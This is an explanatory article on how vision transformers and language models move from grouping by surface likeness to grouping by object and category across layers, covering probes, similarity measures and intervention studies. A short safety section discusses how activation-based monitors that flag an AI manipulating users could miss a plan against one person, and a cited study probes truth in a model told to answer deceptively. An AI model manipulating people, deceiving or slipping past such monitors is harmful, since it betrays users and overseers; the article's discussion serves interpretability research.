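# How deep networks shift from grouping by individual object to grouping by category across their layers

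## Three ways a network can group what it sees

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer produces a new description of the input in the form of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Things with similar vectors are grouped together, in the sense that later layers tend to process them in the same way. These groups change from layer to layer. In early layers, things that look alike tend to have similar vectors. In later layers, the parts of a single object may have similar vectors. Later still, members of the same category may have them, so that two different cars have nearly the same description because both are cars. Researchers have looked for this shift in image, speech and language models, and their results conflict on how complete it is and which kinds of training produce it.

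Networks differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them often use relative depth, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 12 of a 24-layer network has a relative depth of 0.5.

### Patches, tokens and attention

Much of the evidence comes from vision transformers, which apply to images a design first built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version, which cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a piece of text. Both the patches and the pieces of text are called tokens. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the 24-layer version, ViT-Large). It then adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. An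 extra summary token, written as CLS, does not correspond to any patch. It gathers information about the whole image, and a classifier uses only this token to produce its final answer.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) divided each 518 by 518 pixel image into 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A single car can cover many patches, and nothing in the input marks which ones belong to it.

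Each token has one vector of constant length, its residual state, throughout the network. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual state as a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. A network that shifts to grouping by category at a late layer may therefore have removed the differences between individual cars, or it may have kept them and only added a larger category component. A measure of overall similarity could give similar results in both cases.

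Layers also move information between tokens, and in a transformer only attention does this. (The other part of each layer, a small feed-forward network, works on every token separately.) A layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual state $h_i$ of token $i$ by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

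The results are the token's query, key and value. The head takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$, scales these scores, and applies a softmax to turn them into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. Token $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so the queries and keys determine how much each token's value contributes.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) gives a reason to consider queries, keys and values separately when asking how a network groups things. In an image of two zebras, a network that labels every relevant patch "zebra" still has to tie each head and leg to the right animal. Across eight pretrained vision transformers, in the attention heads most sensitive to individuals, queries and keys better distinguished two members of the same category, while values better preserved the category. All three are projections of the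 same residual state, so a single token can carry both distinctions.

### Two identical cars, a third car and a boat

Li and colleagues built a test image that distinguishes three bases for grouping. It shows two identical red cars (A and B), a red car of another make (C), and a red boat.

Grouping by surface likeness puts things together when they look alike. All four objects are red, so by colour they form one group. Grouping by instance puts things together only when they belong to the same individual object, which gives four groups, however alike A and B may look. Grouping by category goes by kind, and gives three cars and one boat. The four objects form six pairs:

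| Pair | Surface likeness (colour) | Instance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A and car B (identical) | alike | different | alike |
| Car A and car C | alike | different | alike |
| Car B and car C | alike | different | alike |
| Car A and the boat | alike | different | different |
| Car B and the boat | alike | different | different |
| Car C and the boat | alike | different | different |

Grouping by surface likeness and grouping by category give the same result for every pair of cars. If a network treats cars A and B as alike, the reason could be that both are red or that both are cars, and only pairs that include the boat can distinguish these explanations. Grouping by instance and grouping by category both separate the boat from the cars, but only grouping by instance separates the cars from one another. A study that compared only cars with boats therefore could not show whether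 a network distinguishes individuals or only categories. Li and colleagues expected the comparisons to get harder in steps, from car against boat, to cars of different makes, to exact duplicates. In the network they examined, the basis that best described the grouping changed with depth.

Two of these definitions depend on a choice. If surface grouping used outline instead of colour, the boat would drop out of the surface group, and the result would match the category column. Category grouping depends on the level chosen. Grouping by make would exclude car C, and grouping by "vehicle" would include the boat. The columns differ in the painted-red scene because surface means colour and category means "car".

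Because the network processes patches, the same ways of grouping also apply to parts of objects, where they conflict more sharply. Grouping by instance puts a tyre and a door of car A together even though they look nothing alike, and separates the front tyres of cars A and B even though they look identical.

The network can tell exact duplicates apart only by their position. Suppose the grid falls on both cars in the same way, so that a patch of A and the matching patch of B contain the same pixels. Without position embeddings, the two patches start with the same vector and so have equal queries, keys and values. Equal queries produce the same scores against every key in the image, and therefore the same weights and the same weighted sum of values. The feed-forward network then turns equal inputs into equal outputs, so the next layer also starts from equal vectors. Li and colleagues prove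 this step for a single attention layer and conclude that position is the only signal that can separate identical patches.

### Three meanings of "instance"

Papers use the word "instance" for different things, often without comment. In the car scene it means an object within an image. *Objects as Addresses* also uses it this way, and its test compares pairs of patches from one object with pairs that span two objects of the same category in the same image.

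In work on training methods, an instance is usually one whole example in a dataset. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, treated every training image as its own class. This turned ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from a problem with 1,000 classes into one with 1.2 million. In this sense, the car scene with all four of its objects is a single instance, and a second photograph of car A would be another. The network was trained only to separate images, yet the resulting vectors could be used to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 original classes with 46.5% accuracy. Wu and colleagues had reason to hope for this, because an ordinary classifier trained only to tell categories apart also learns which ones look alike. Given a picture of a leopard, it gives high scores to "jaguar" and "cheetah" and a low one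 to "bookcase", though nobody has told it which categories are related.

In a third usage, from research on language, the individual is a person or thing named in a text, usually called an entity. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, asked whether a model's vectors for different mentions of one entity cluster together, apart from those of other entities. One name can refer to several entities. For example, "Obama" may be Barack or Michelle, and "Georgia" may be a country or a US state. One entity can also have several names, such as the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". Surface likeness in a text is similarity of spelling, so grouping by it can merge different entities and separate mentions of the same one.

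A result about one of these meanings need not hold for another. A network can use position to tell apart two identical cars in a photograph, but it needs context and background knowledge to tell which Obama a sentence refers to. Similarly, a network that can tell a million photographs apart may not be able to tell apart two cars within one of them, because the whole-image task can reward a vector that encodes "street with red vehicles" without distinguishing the individual cars.

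### How training affects what counts as alike

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts 25 vision transformers into four families by training task.

Supervised networks learn from images that people have labelled by category. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, argue that such labels often reduce everything in a picture to one concept from a fixed list. Their method, DINO, uses no labels. It takes several crops of one image and trains a "student" network to give the same output for each crop as a "teacher" network gives for a different, large crop. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. If a photo shows a street, a close-up of one car's tyre and a view of the whole scene should therefore produce similar outputs. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*,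 place this method in a line of work that became popular with instance classification, where "instance" means a single image in the dataset. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors to DINO.

CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Given a batch of $N$ images and $N$ texts, CLIP has to pick out the $N$ true pairs among the $N^2$ possible ones, which moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Masked reconstruction needs neither labels nor captions. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid about 75% of each image's patches and trained a network, the masked autoencoder (MAE), to fill in the missing pixels. This network has to predict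 exact colour and texture, which a network predicting category labels can ignore.

The families overlap. DINOv2's training objective also includes a masked-patch term, so comparing it with MAE does not isolate the effect of masking. Published models also differ in their training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference by training CLIP and DINO from scratch with one architecture on the same 10 million images. The two networks had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 66.4%, but differed in which images they scored as similar. Pairs that only CLIP scored as very similar tended to share a type of object or a piece of written text, while pairs that only DINO scored as very similar tended to share a colour scheme or style. On a benchmark of visually similar cars, a task close to telling car C from car A, CLIP reached 74.7% and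 DINO 54.1%. Training can evidently change which images a network treats as alike even when broad accuracy stays the same, but this comparison used vectors for whole images, so it does not show how either network treats the objects inside them.

### Why the difference matters for safety

Li and colleagues contrast recognising "my coffee mug on the desk" with recognising just "a mug". For an AI assistant, the matching contrast is between this user and users in general. This parallel is an argument that needs evidence from language models themselves, because a user isn't a region of an image and often isn't named in the conversation. The model has only what the person writes and whatever the operator supplies.

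Suppose a nurse asks a language model about two patients of the same age with the same diagnosis, one of whom is allergic to penicillin. The patients are roughly analogous to cars A and B. If the layers that shape the answer represent both patients almost identically, the advice may suit that kind of patient but harm the one with the allergy. Sakata and colleagues point to the same risk in simpler cases, where swapping two entities that are very close in meaning can still make a statement false. An assistant that adapts to its user also faces this risk, since it may respond to the category "a user in her twenties" and miss what this user said about her own health ten messages ago.

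The distinction also affects safety monitors, some of which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors and flag, for instance, attempts to manipulate the user. A monitor that reads a layer where "this user" barely differs from "users" could flag a harmless discussion of how advertisers manipulate customers, or miss a plan against one person because it resembles general talk about people. Its developers might never notice, because a monitor that has learned only the general topic will pass their tests if every example of manipulation has an individual target and every harmless example is about an unrelated subject. Similarly, comparing red cars only with each other cannot separate colour from category.

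## How grouping is measured at each layer

Researchers can measure which inputs a layer groups together by taking one input and listing the others whose vectors at that layer are closest to its own. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, did this with a photograph of a dog and a pool of 100,000 images. In all four networks they compared, the photograph's nearest neighbours at the second layer all had a green natural background, often a lawn.

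A single list of nearest neighbours can mislead, so the researchers also counted how often neighbouring images shared surface properties. They computed each image's edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness from its pixels. For each property, they selected the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which made nine groups. If a layer arranged the images at random, an image would share a group with about 15.2% of its ten nearest neighbours. In early layers, the share was above 48% for every network, so surface similarity clearly influenced which images were close together.

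Neighbour lists also show how much the grouping changes between two layers, A and B. Take each image's nearest neighbour at layer A, and look up how that neighbour ranks at layer B. Mahaut and Baroni average these ranks over all $N$ images and rescale them, which gives a measure called information imbalance:

$$\text{imbalance from A to B} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the rank, at layer B, of the image nearest to image $n$ at layer A. With 10,000 images, unrelated layers give an average rank of about 5,000 and so a value of about 1, while an average rank of 50 gives 0.01. The value from A to B can differ from the value from B to A. If layer A separates everything that layer B separates and more, neighbours at A will usually be close at B, but neighbours at B may be far apart at A.

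"Closest" needs a definition, and the usual one is cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Each dimension contributes one term to this sum, so a few very large dimensions can largely determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this in four language models. In the last layer of one of these models, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180, while the other 767 stayed near zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. With these values, any two words have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whatever they mean. Without that dimension, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

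Standardising each dimension (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) largely fixed the problem, and late layers that had seemed to lose word meaning turned out to have kept it. A change in raw cosine similarity at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that grouping has changed until someone has checked which dimensions cause the change in similarity.

### Probes for pairs of patches

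A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input while the network stays frozen. It learns how much weight to give each dimension, whereas a similarity measure uses a fixed rule. For their same-object probe, Li and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people outlined the objects. At each layer, they sampled 64 patches per image and trained the probe to judge whether each pair of patches belonged to the same object.

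They compared several formulas. In each of them, $x$ and $y$ are the residual states of the two patches, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The linear probe adds up weighted features of the two patches:

$$\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

Here $W$ is a single row of weights, one per dimension. In the quadratic probe, $W$ is a square matrix, and the probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other:

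$$\sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

To see why the difference matters, suppose a network marks every patch of car A with +1 and every patch of car B with −1.

| Pair | $x$ | $y$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from car A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Both from car B | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| One from each | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The linear probe fails even though the features contain the needed information, because it can only apply one threshold to the sum. Different-object pairs have a sum of 0, which lies between the sums for the two kinds of same-object pair. A threshold at +1, for example, accepts the pairs from car A but rejects those from car B. Changing $W$ only rescales the sums or flips their signs, so 0 stays in the middle. The quadratic probe can use the product, which is +1 for both kinds of same-object pair and −1 for different-object pairs, so a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly.

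Real vectors have many dimensions, and the matrix $W$ selects which ones to multiply. If the first number in each vector stands for redness and the second is the car's mark, this matrix ignores the colour and compares only the marks:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A same-car pair then scores $\sigma(5) \approx 0.99$ and a different-car pair $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.01$. Attention has the same form as the quadratic probe, since the product of a query and a key is $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$. An attention head in the next layer could therefore detect the same kind of relation as the probe. Li and colleagues found that the quadratic probe clearly beat the linear one in DINOv2-Large.

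The name "linear probe" does not always mean this formula. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, gives it to a probe that first multiplies the two vectors dimension by dimension (written $x \odot y$) and then takes a weighted sum:

$$w^\top (x \odot y) + b$$

Singal's linear probe is linear in the products, so it solves the two-car example. It is the quadratic probe with every off-diagonal entry of $W$ set to zero, which Li and colleagues call a diagonal quadratic probe. A layer can therefore score high on Singal's linear probe and low on Li and colleagues' linear probe.

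Li and colleagues also tried probes that label each patch separately and then compare the labels. Their class probe gives each patch a list of probabilities over categories, $p$ for one patch and $q$ for the other, and scores the pair by $p^\top q$. If both patches get probability 1 for "car", the pair scores 1, even if the patches come from different cars. Their identity probe uses numbered objects instead of categories. The quadratic probe beat both, and Li and colleagues conclude that the network encodes more than category. Its win over the class probe supports this, but its win over the identity probe is harder to interpret because it is arbitrary which car counts as "object 1". The identity probe therefore had to solve an extra matching problem during training, which may have made it do worse.

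More flexible probes usually score higher, and the choice of probe can change the size of a measured effect. Singal measured how much less often a probe links two patches of one object when they are far apart. In DINOv3, the rate dropped with all three probes, by 0.19 with the quadratic probe, 0.33 with the probe on products and 0.44 with a small neural network.

A very flexible probe may learn the task by itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave every word a random label, trained the same probe on those labels, and subtracted that score from the probe's score on the real task. A probe that does almost as well on random labels is mostly memorising.

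### What guessing and distance can score

In a photograph with many objects, most pairs of patches come from different objects. A probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time on Li and colleagues' data. Their best result, 90.2% for DINOv2-Large, has to be read against that figure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use a formula for the share of errors that a probe removes:

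$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.902 - 0.726}{1 - 0.726} \approx 0.64$$

Giving the same answer for every pair is wrong on 27.4% of pairs, while the probe is wrong on 9.8%, so the probe removes about 64% of the errors. A stronger baseline, which applies one learned threshold to the distance between the two patches' embeddings, reached 77.16% accuracy. The probe removes 57% of that baseline's errors.

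Li and colleagues also report that their probe beat cosine similarity. But their printed formula for that baseline puts a minus sign on the similarity, so patches that are more alike get a lower chance of belonging together. Unless this is a misprint, the baseline was too easy to beat. Singal's comparison is fairer because it uses a cosine similarity threshold tuned to do equally well on both kinds of pair.

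Training on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, as Singal did, removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. Reporting the AUC also removes it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same-object pair scores above a randomly chosen different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5 however common each kind of pair is.

Neither remedy deals with distance. Two patches of one object are usually close together, and a probe can exploit this without any notion of an object. *Objects as Addresses* measured how far this cue goes on COCO, another set of outlined photographs. For pairs on objects of the same category, distance alone reached an AUC of .79. Its remedy was to build matched pairs, in these steps:

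1. Divide each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Assign a patch to an object if that object fills at least 60% of its usable pixels.
2. Keep images with at least two objects of one category, each covering two or more patches, and at least eight object patches in all.
3. List the positive pairs (two patches of one object) and the negative pairs (patches of two different objects of the same category). Both patches always come from the same image.
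4. Sort the pairs by offset, meaning the number of rows and columns from one patch to the other, with direction. An offset of (+3, +1) is three rows down and one column right.
5. At each offset, sample equally many positive and negative pairs, up to 12 of each. Drop the image if fewer than 24 pairs remain.
6. Score every pair, compute one AUC per image, and average over images.

Suppose a picture of two zebras has 80 positive and 5 negative pairs at an offset of (0, +1), and 3 positive and 40 negative pairs at (0, +6). The procedure keeps 5 of each at the first offset and 3 of each at the second. The offset then no longer predicts whether a pair is positive, so the AUC for distance falls to chance. Category doesn't predict it either, because both patches in every pair show a zebra. This makes the test far harder than the unmatched one, and cosine similarity between residual states scored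 only slightly above chance on it.

This result still calls for some caution because patches of two different zebras can lie one column apart only where the animals touch or overlap, so the short offsets mainly test those borders. Appearance also remains a cue, since a brown horse and a white horse differ in colour as well as identity. To remove this cue, *Objects as Addresses* pasted pixel-identical copies of one zebra into a scene. *I Walk the Line* (2026) used artificial shapes that control for both closeness and surface similarity. Its probes still did better when the shapes formed continuous lines, so the networks were responding to more than those two cues.

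Matching objects by size can also make an apparent finding disappear. In Singal's data, partly hidden objects at first seemed to hold together 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they also tend to be larger in ADE20K. When Singal compared objects of similar size, the advantage fell to 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

### The surface floor

The .79 from distance is an example of a surface floor, the score that superficial cues allow without the network's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets each probe score between this floor and a ceiling, the best score that the complete input permits:

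$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe score of 0.90 covers half the gap between a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 1. If the floor is 0.97, a probe can score at most 0.03 above it, which leaves almost no room to measure a difference.

Garg computed floors for several well-known studies of language models. One study reported that a model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour, represents the board. A simple classifier that used who had placed each disc, but ignored flips, got 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When the probe instead distinguished "mine" from "theirs", it got 99% against a floor of 81%, which is good evidence that the model does track them.

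The floor can also depend on the test set. Some models appear to represent whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, counts of letter and word sequences alone set a floor of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score is little evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text floor dropped to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Researchers have to choose which features count as superficial, and Garg recommends choosing before looking at the probe's score. A weak classifier can also set the floor too low and make the model look better than it is. This problem is serious for probes that predict a user's age or education, because the user's own words can reveal the answer.

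### Dominant, decodable and used

Similarity measures and probes answer different questions, and neither shows what a network does with a distinction. It helps to keep three terms apart:

| Term | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | The distinction governs overall similarity | Nearest neighbours or cosine similarity |
| Decodable | A probe can recover the distinction | A trained probe, compared with the surface floor |
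| Used | The network's behaviour depends on the distinction | An intervention that changes the activations |

A probe can decode a distinction that has little effect on the similarity between vectors. Suppose two patches have vectors of 1,024 numbers, each +1 or −1, that differ only in the number marking whether the patch belongs to car A or car B. Their cosine similarity is 1,022/1,024, or about 0.998, yet a probe that uses only that number can tell the cars apart every time.

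*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that needs only a weighted sum and a hard one that needs a complicated combination. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Plots of the main directions of variation showed clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. In a standard similarity analysis, the network looked much like one that had learned only the easy feature.

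The order of learning explains part of this imbalance, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) draws on the original experiments to warn that many analyses favour whatever varies most. A late layer may therefore give cars A and B almost the same vector and still support behaviour that depends on the difference between them.

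Conversely, a probe can detect information that the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several reasons why a high probe score can mislead. The probe may have found a correlate of the property, later layers may ignore the information, or a flexible probe may have fitted noise.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. They told it to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and examined a probe that reads truth from layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to break the activations into 16,384 possible features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 22 features appeared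 in the top 200 of both lists.

Finally, they removed features from the activations and let the model finish its answer. Removing features from the top of both lists changed the answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%. This is one model on one narrow task, but it shows that a probe can rely heavily on features that hardly affect the output.

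A near-perfect probe score does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that scored at least 0.999 at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Changing the activations along one direction at a chosen layer had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which was not distinguishable from chance.

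Almost any damage to a network's activations can make it perform worse, so an intervention needs a control, usually a random change of the same size. Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each patch's vector that their probe reads, so that patches received the object signal of other patches. A measure of how well the network's features could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving each patch its object's average signal instead raised the measure to 37.0%. The improvement is harder to explain as general damage, but they report no random change of equal size, and they say they have not established a causal link to task performance.

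*Objects as Addresses* edited one attention head's query for a patch on person A, using part of the query from a patch on person B. The head's attention moved towards person B, while a control edit, random but equal in size, left it mostly in place. But attention in later heads still favoured person A. The edited signal controlled where that head attended, but changing it did not change which person the rest of the network associated with the patch.

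### Why depth cannot add information

Probe scores often rise from one layer to the next, but the full set of tokens cannot gain information about the image. A trained network is normally deterministic, so the tokens at one layer completely determine the tokens at the next. If two images produce exactly the same tokens at layer 5, they will also produce the same tokens at every later layer.

The general rule is called the data-processing inequality. For an input $X$, any fact $T$ about it, and the complete set of tokens $H_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it states:

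$$I(T; X) \ge I(T; H_\ell) \ge I(T; H_{\ell+1})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the rule to probing and proved that the language model BERT cannot hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. The network's weights contain knowledge from training, such as what cars usually look like, which helps the network interpret the image but adds no information about which car the image shows.

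Later layers can make information easier to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares this to decrypting a message that contains the enemy's plans. The plans were there all along, but someone with limited computing power can use them only after decryption. In the two-car example, a layer could multiply the two marks and store the product. A linear probe that failed on earlier layers would then succeed, although the marks were there from the start. A rising probe score shows that the information has become more accessible to that kind of probe.

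Layers can also move information between tokens. The summary token starts out the same for every image and gains information through attention, but even at the end it may lack much of what the patches hold. Huang and colleagues showed DINOv2-Large pictures of 18 coloured shapes and used probes to detect which combinations, such as a red square, were present. Using only the summary token, a linear probe removed 37% of the errors, a quadratic probe 63% and a deep neural network 64%. A probe that read all the patches removed 97%. Someone who tested only the summary token could wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented which colour went with which shape. A same-object probe has a similar limit because it reads only two patches at a time.

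A score that falls with depth may mean the network has lost information, but does not prove it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, and the error rose sharply at layer 21 of DINOv2-Large. They suggest that the network discards position information once it is no longer needed. But the error would also rise if that information had moved to other tokens or taken a form that a linear probe cannot read.

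Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for text models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In standard models that predict the next token, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero if training starts from random weights in the usual way. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Exceptions can arise from rounding the numbers coarsely to save memory (quantization) or from deliberately giving two words the same starting vector. So if a language model seems to merge two people in its late layers, the difference between them has probably become small or hard to read rather than disappeared. The proof does not cover vision transformers, so their late layers may lose some of the difference between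 two cars in a photograph.

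## From surface likeness to whole objects in the early and middle layers

A vision transformer starts with patches that record only pixels and positions, so at first it can relate them only by colour, texture and place. Attention can strengthen these similarities. If a head's query and key matrices both pick out redness, pairs of red patches get high attention scores, and each red patch receives a weighted sum made up mostly of other red patches' values. The layer adds this sum to the patch's residual state, which makes the red patches more alike.

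Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, tested this with images of small shapes in four rows. Alternate rows differed in one property, such as hue, orientation or size. For each dimension of a layer's attention output, they averaged the values over the two kinds of shape, giving $A_1$ and $A_2$, and computed a grouping index:

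$$\frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

The index is 0 if a dimension responds equally to both kinds of shape and 1 if it responds to only one. In a standard 12-layer vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 at every layer for every property, and for hue it exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. The figure of 0.2 is hard to interpret because an absolute difference can't be negative, so random variation also pushes the index above 0. The value for hue is more informative because it stands out from the values for other properties in the same layer. These results all measure grouping by surface likeness, which puts two red circles in one group even though they are separate objects.

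In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested 16 networks on photographs that each show several similar objects and one that stands out. In most of the networks, patches in early layers attended mainly to the "same objects", while later layers attended more to the background and to objects of the other kind. "Same objects" includes separate but similar ones, so in a picture of five oranges and a lemon, a patch on one orange that attends to another orange counts too. The early pattern therefore fits grouping by likeness at least as well as grouping by instance.

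They also analysed the attention weights without any images. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ depends on the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, which a singular value decomposition splits into pairs of directions:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_n \sigma_n \,(u_n^\top h_i)(v_n^\top h_j)$$

Here $u_n$ and $v_n$ are the directions that the query and key tokens, respectively, have to match, and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the pair. If $u_n$ and $v_n$ both represent redness, red patches attend to red patches, and the cosine similarity is 1. If $u_n$ represents tyres and $v_n$ represents car doors, tyre patches attend to door patches, and the similarity may be close to 0. Pan and colleagues found that the average similarity, weighted by $\sigma_n$, was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth.

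Training affects this trend. In SimMIM, a network that learns by predicting hidden pixels, attention to similar patches rose again in the last layers, but this rise disappeared after fine-tuning on image classification. The DINO networks also showed a late rise.

A network can attend to dissimilar patches and still group by object, and it may even have to. A tyre and a door look nothing alike, so a network that linked only similar patches could not group them as parts of the same car.

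Individual neurons change with depth in a similar order. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four 12-layer vision transformers. They recorded which of 113,305 images activated each neuron most, then used CLIP to find which of 20,000 common English words best fitted those images. They kept only the labels with an above-average fit, which left roughly 320 of the 768 neurons in each layer. Colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer, where 19 neurons of the supervised network were all labelled "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. Texture labels were most common in MAE, where they accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers.

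These labels go from surface likeness to category with no individual-object stage in between, but the method could not have found such a stage because English has no word for one particular car. A neuron that marked every patch of whichever car stood on the left would get a poor or misleading label. Detecting such groups requires a test on pairs of patches.

### Following an outline

Grouping by likeness alone can't join parts of an object that look different or separate two objects that look the same. Continuity can help with both. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people organise what they see, observed that pieces forming a smooth curve tend to look like parts of one thing.

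Vision transformers learn components that could detect this cue. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes thousands of hand-labelled features, including a set of curve detectors in the second layer of a supervised network. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. Some of the earliest features depend on the patch grid. One detects an L-shaped corner only when it falls entirely inside a single patch.

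To follow an edge further, the network has to compare neighbouring patches. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) found attention heads suited to this in networks from all six training methods they studied. Each of these heads attends to a position at a fixed offset from the current patch, such as directly above it, so the network can detect which features are next to each other and how they are arranged.

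In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori searched for heads that respond to continuity itself. They drew a blob, took one patch of its border and slid it in and out of line with the rest. At each step, they measured how strongly the neighbouring border patches attended to it. They then repeated the test with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels but breaks the outline. The ratio of the two measurements gives a score for each head:

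$$S = \frac{\text{attention to the patch in its normal orientation}}{\text{attention to the patch when rotated}}$$

A head with a score of 3 attends three times as strongly when the outline continues. Across seven networks, most high-scoring heads were in the first four of 12 layers. Scores from blobs, open curves and photographed objects had an average correlation of 0.664, so largely the same heads responded to all three.

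Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether continuity helps a network tell objects apart. They trained quadratic same-object probes on pairs of identical blobs placed 5 to 12 pixels apart, then tested the probes on new blobs, some intact and some with their patches rotated or shuffled. Depending on the network, the best accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 99.0% on intact blobs and from 81.3% to 87.3% on scrambled ones, compared with 50.1% for giving the same answer every time. Intact outlines therefore raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points, while most of the probes' success came from other cues, such as closeness. This gain may overstate the role of continuity, since the probes were trained only on intact blobs and unfamiliarity alone could have lowered their accuracy on scrambled ones.

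Finally, they replaced the outputs of the five most continuity-sensitive heads with their averages. This lowered the probes' accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each network, this gap was typically larger than when they replaced randomly chosen heads. They call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary", partly because some of the random sets probably included continuity heads.

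At about the same depth, networks distinguish an image's main object from its background. Walmer and colleagues compared attention maps with hand-drawn outlines and found that the overlap stopped improving around layers 3 to 6 of 12, whatever the training method. This task is easier than separating two cars, since a network can succeed by treating both as foreground.

### Testing for whole objects

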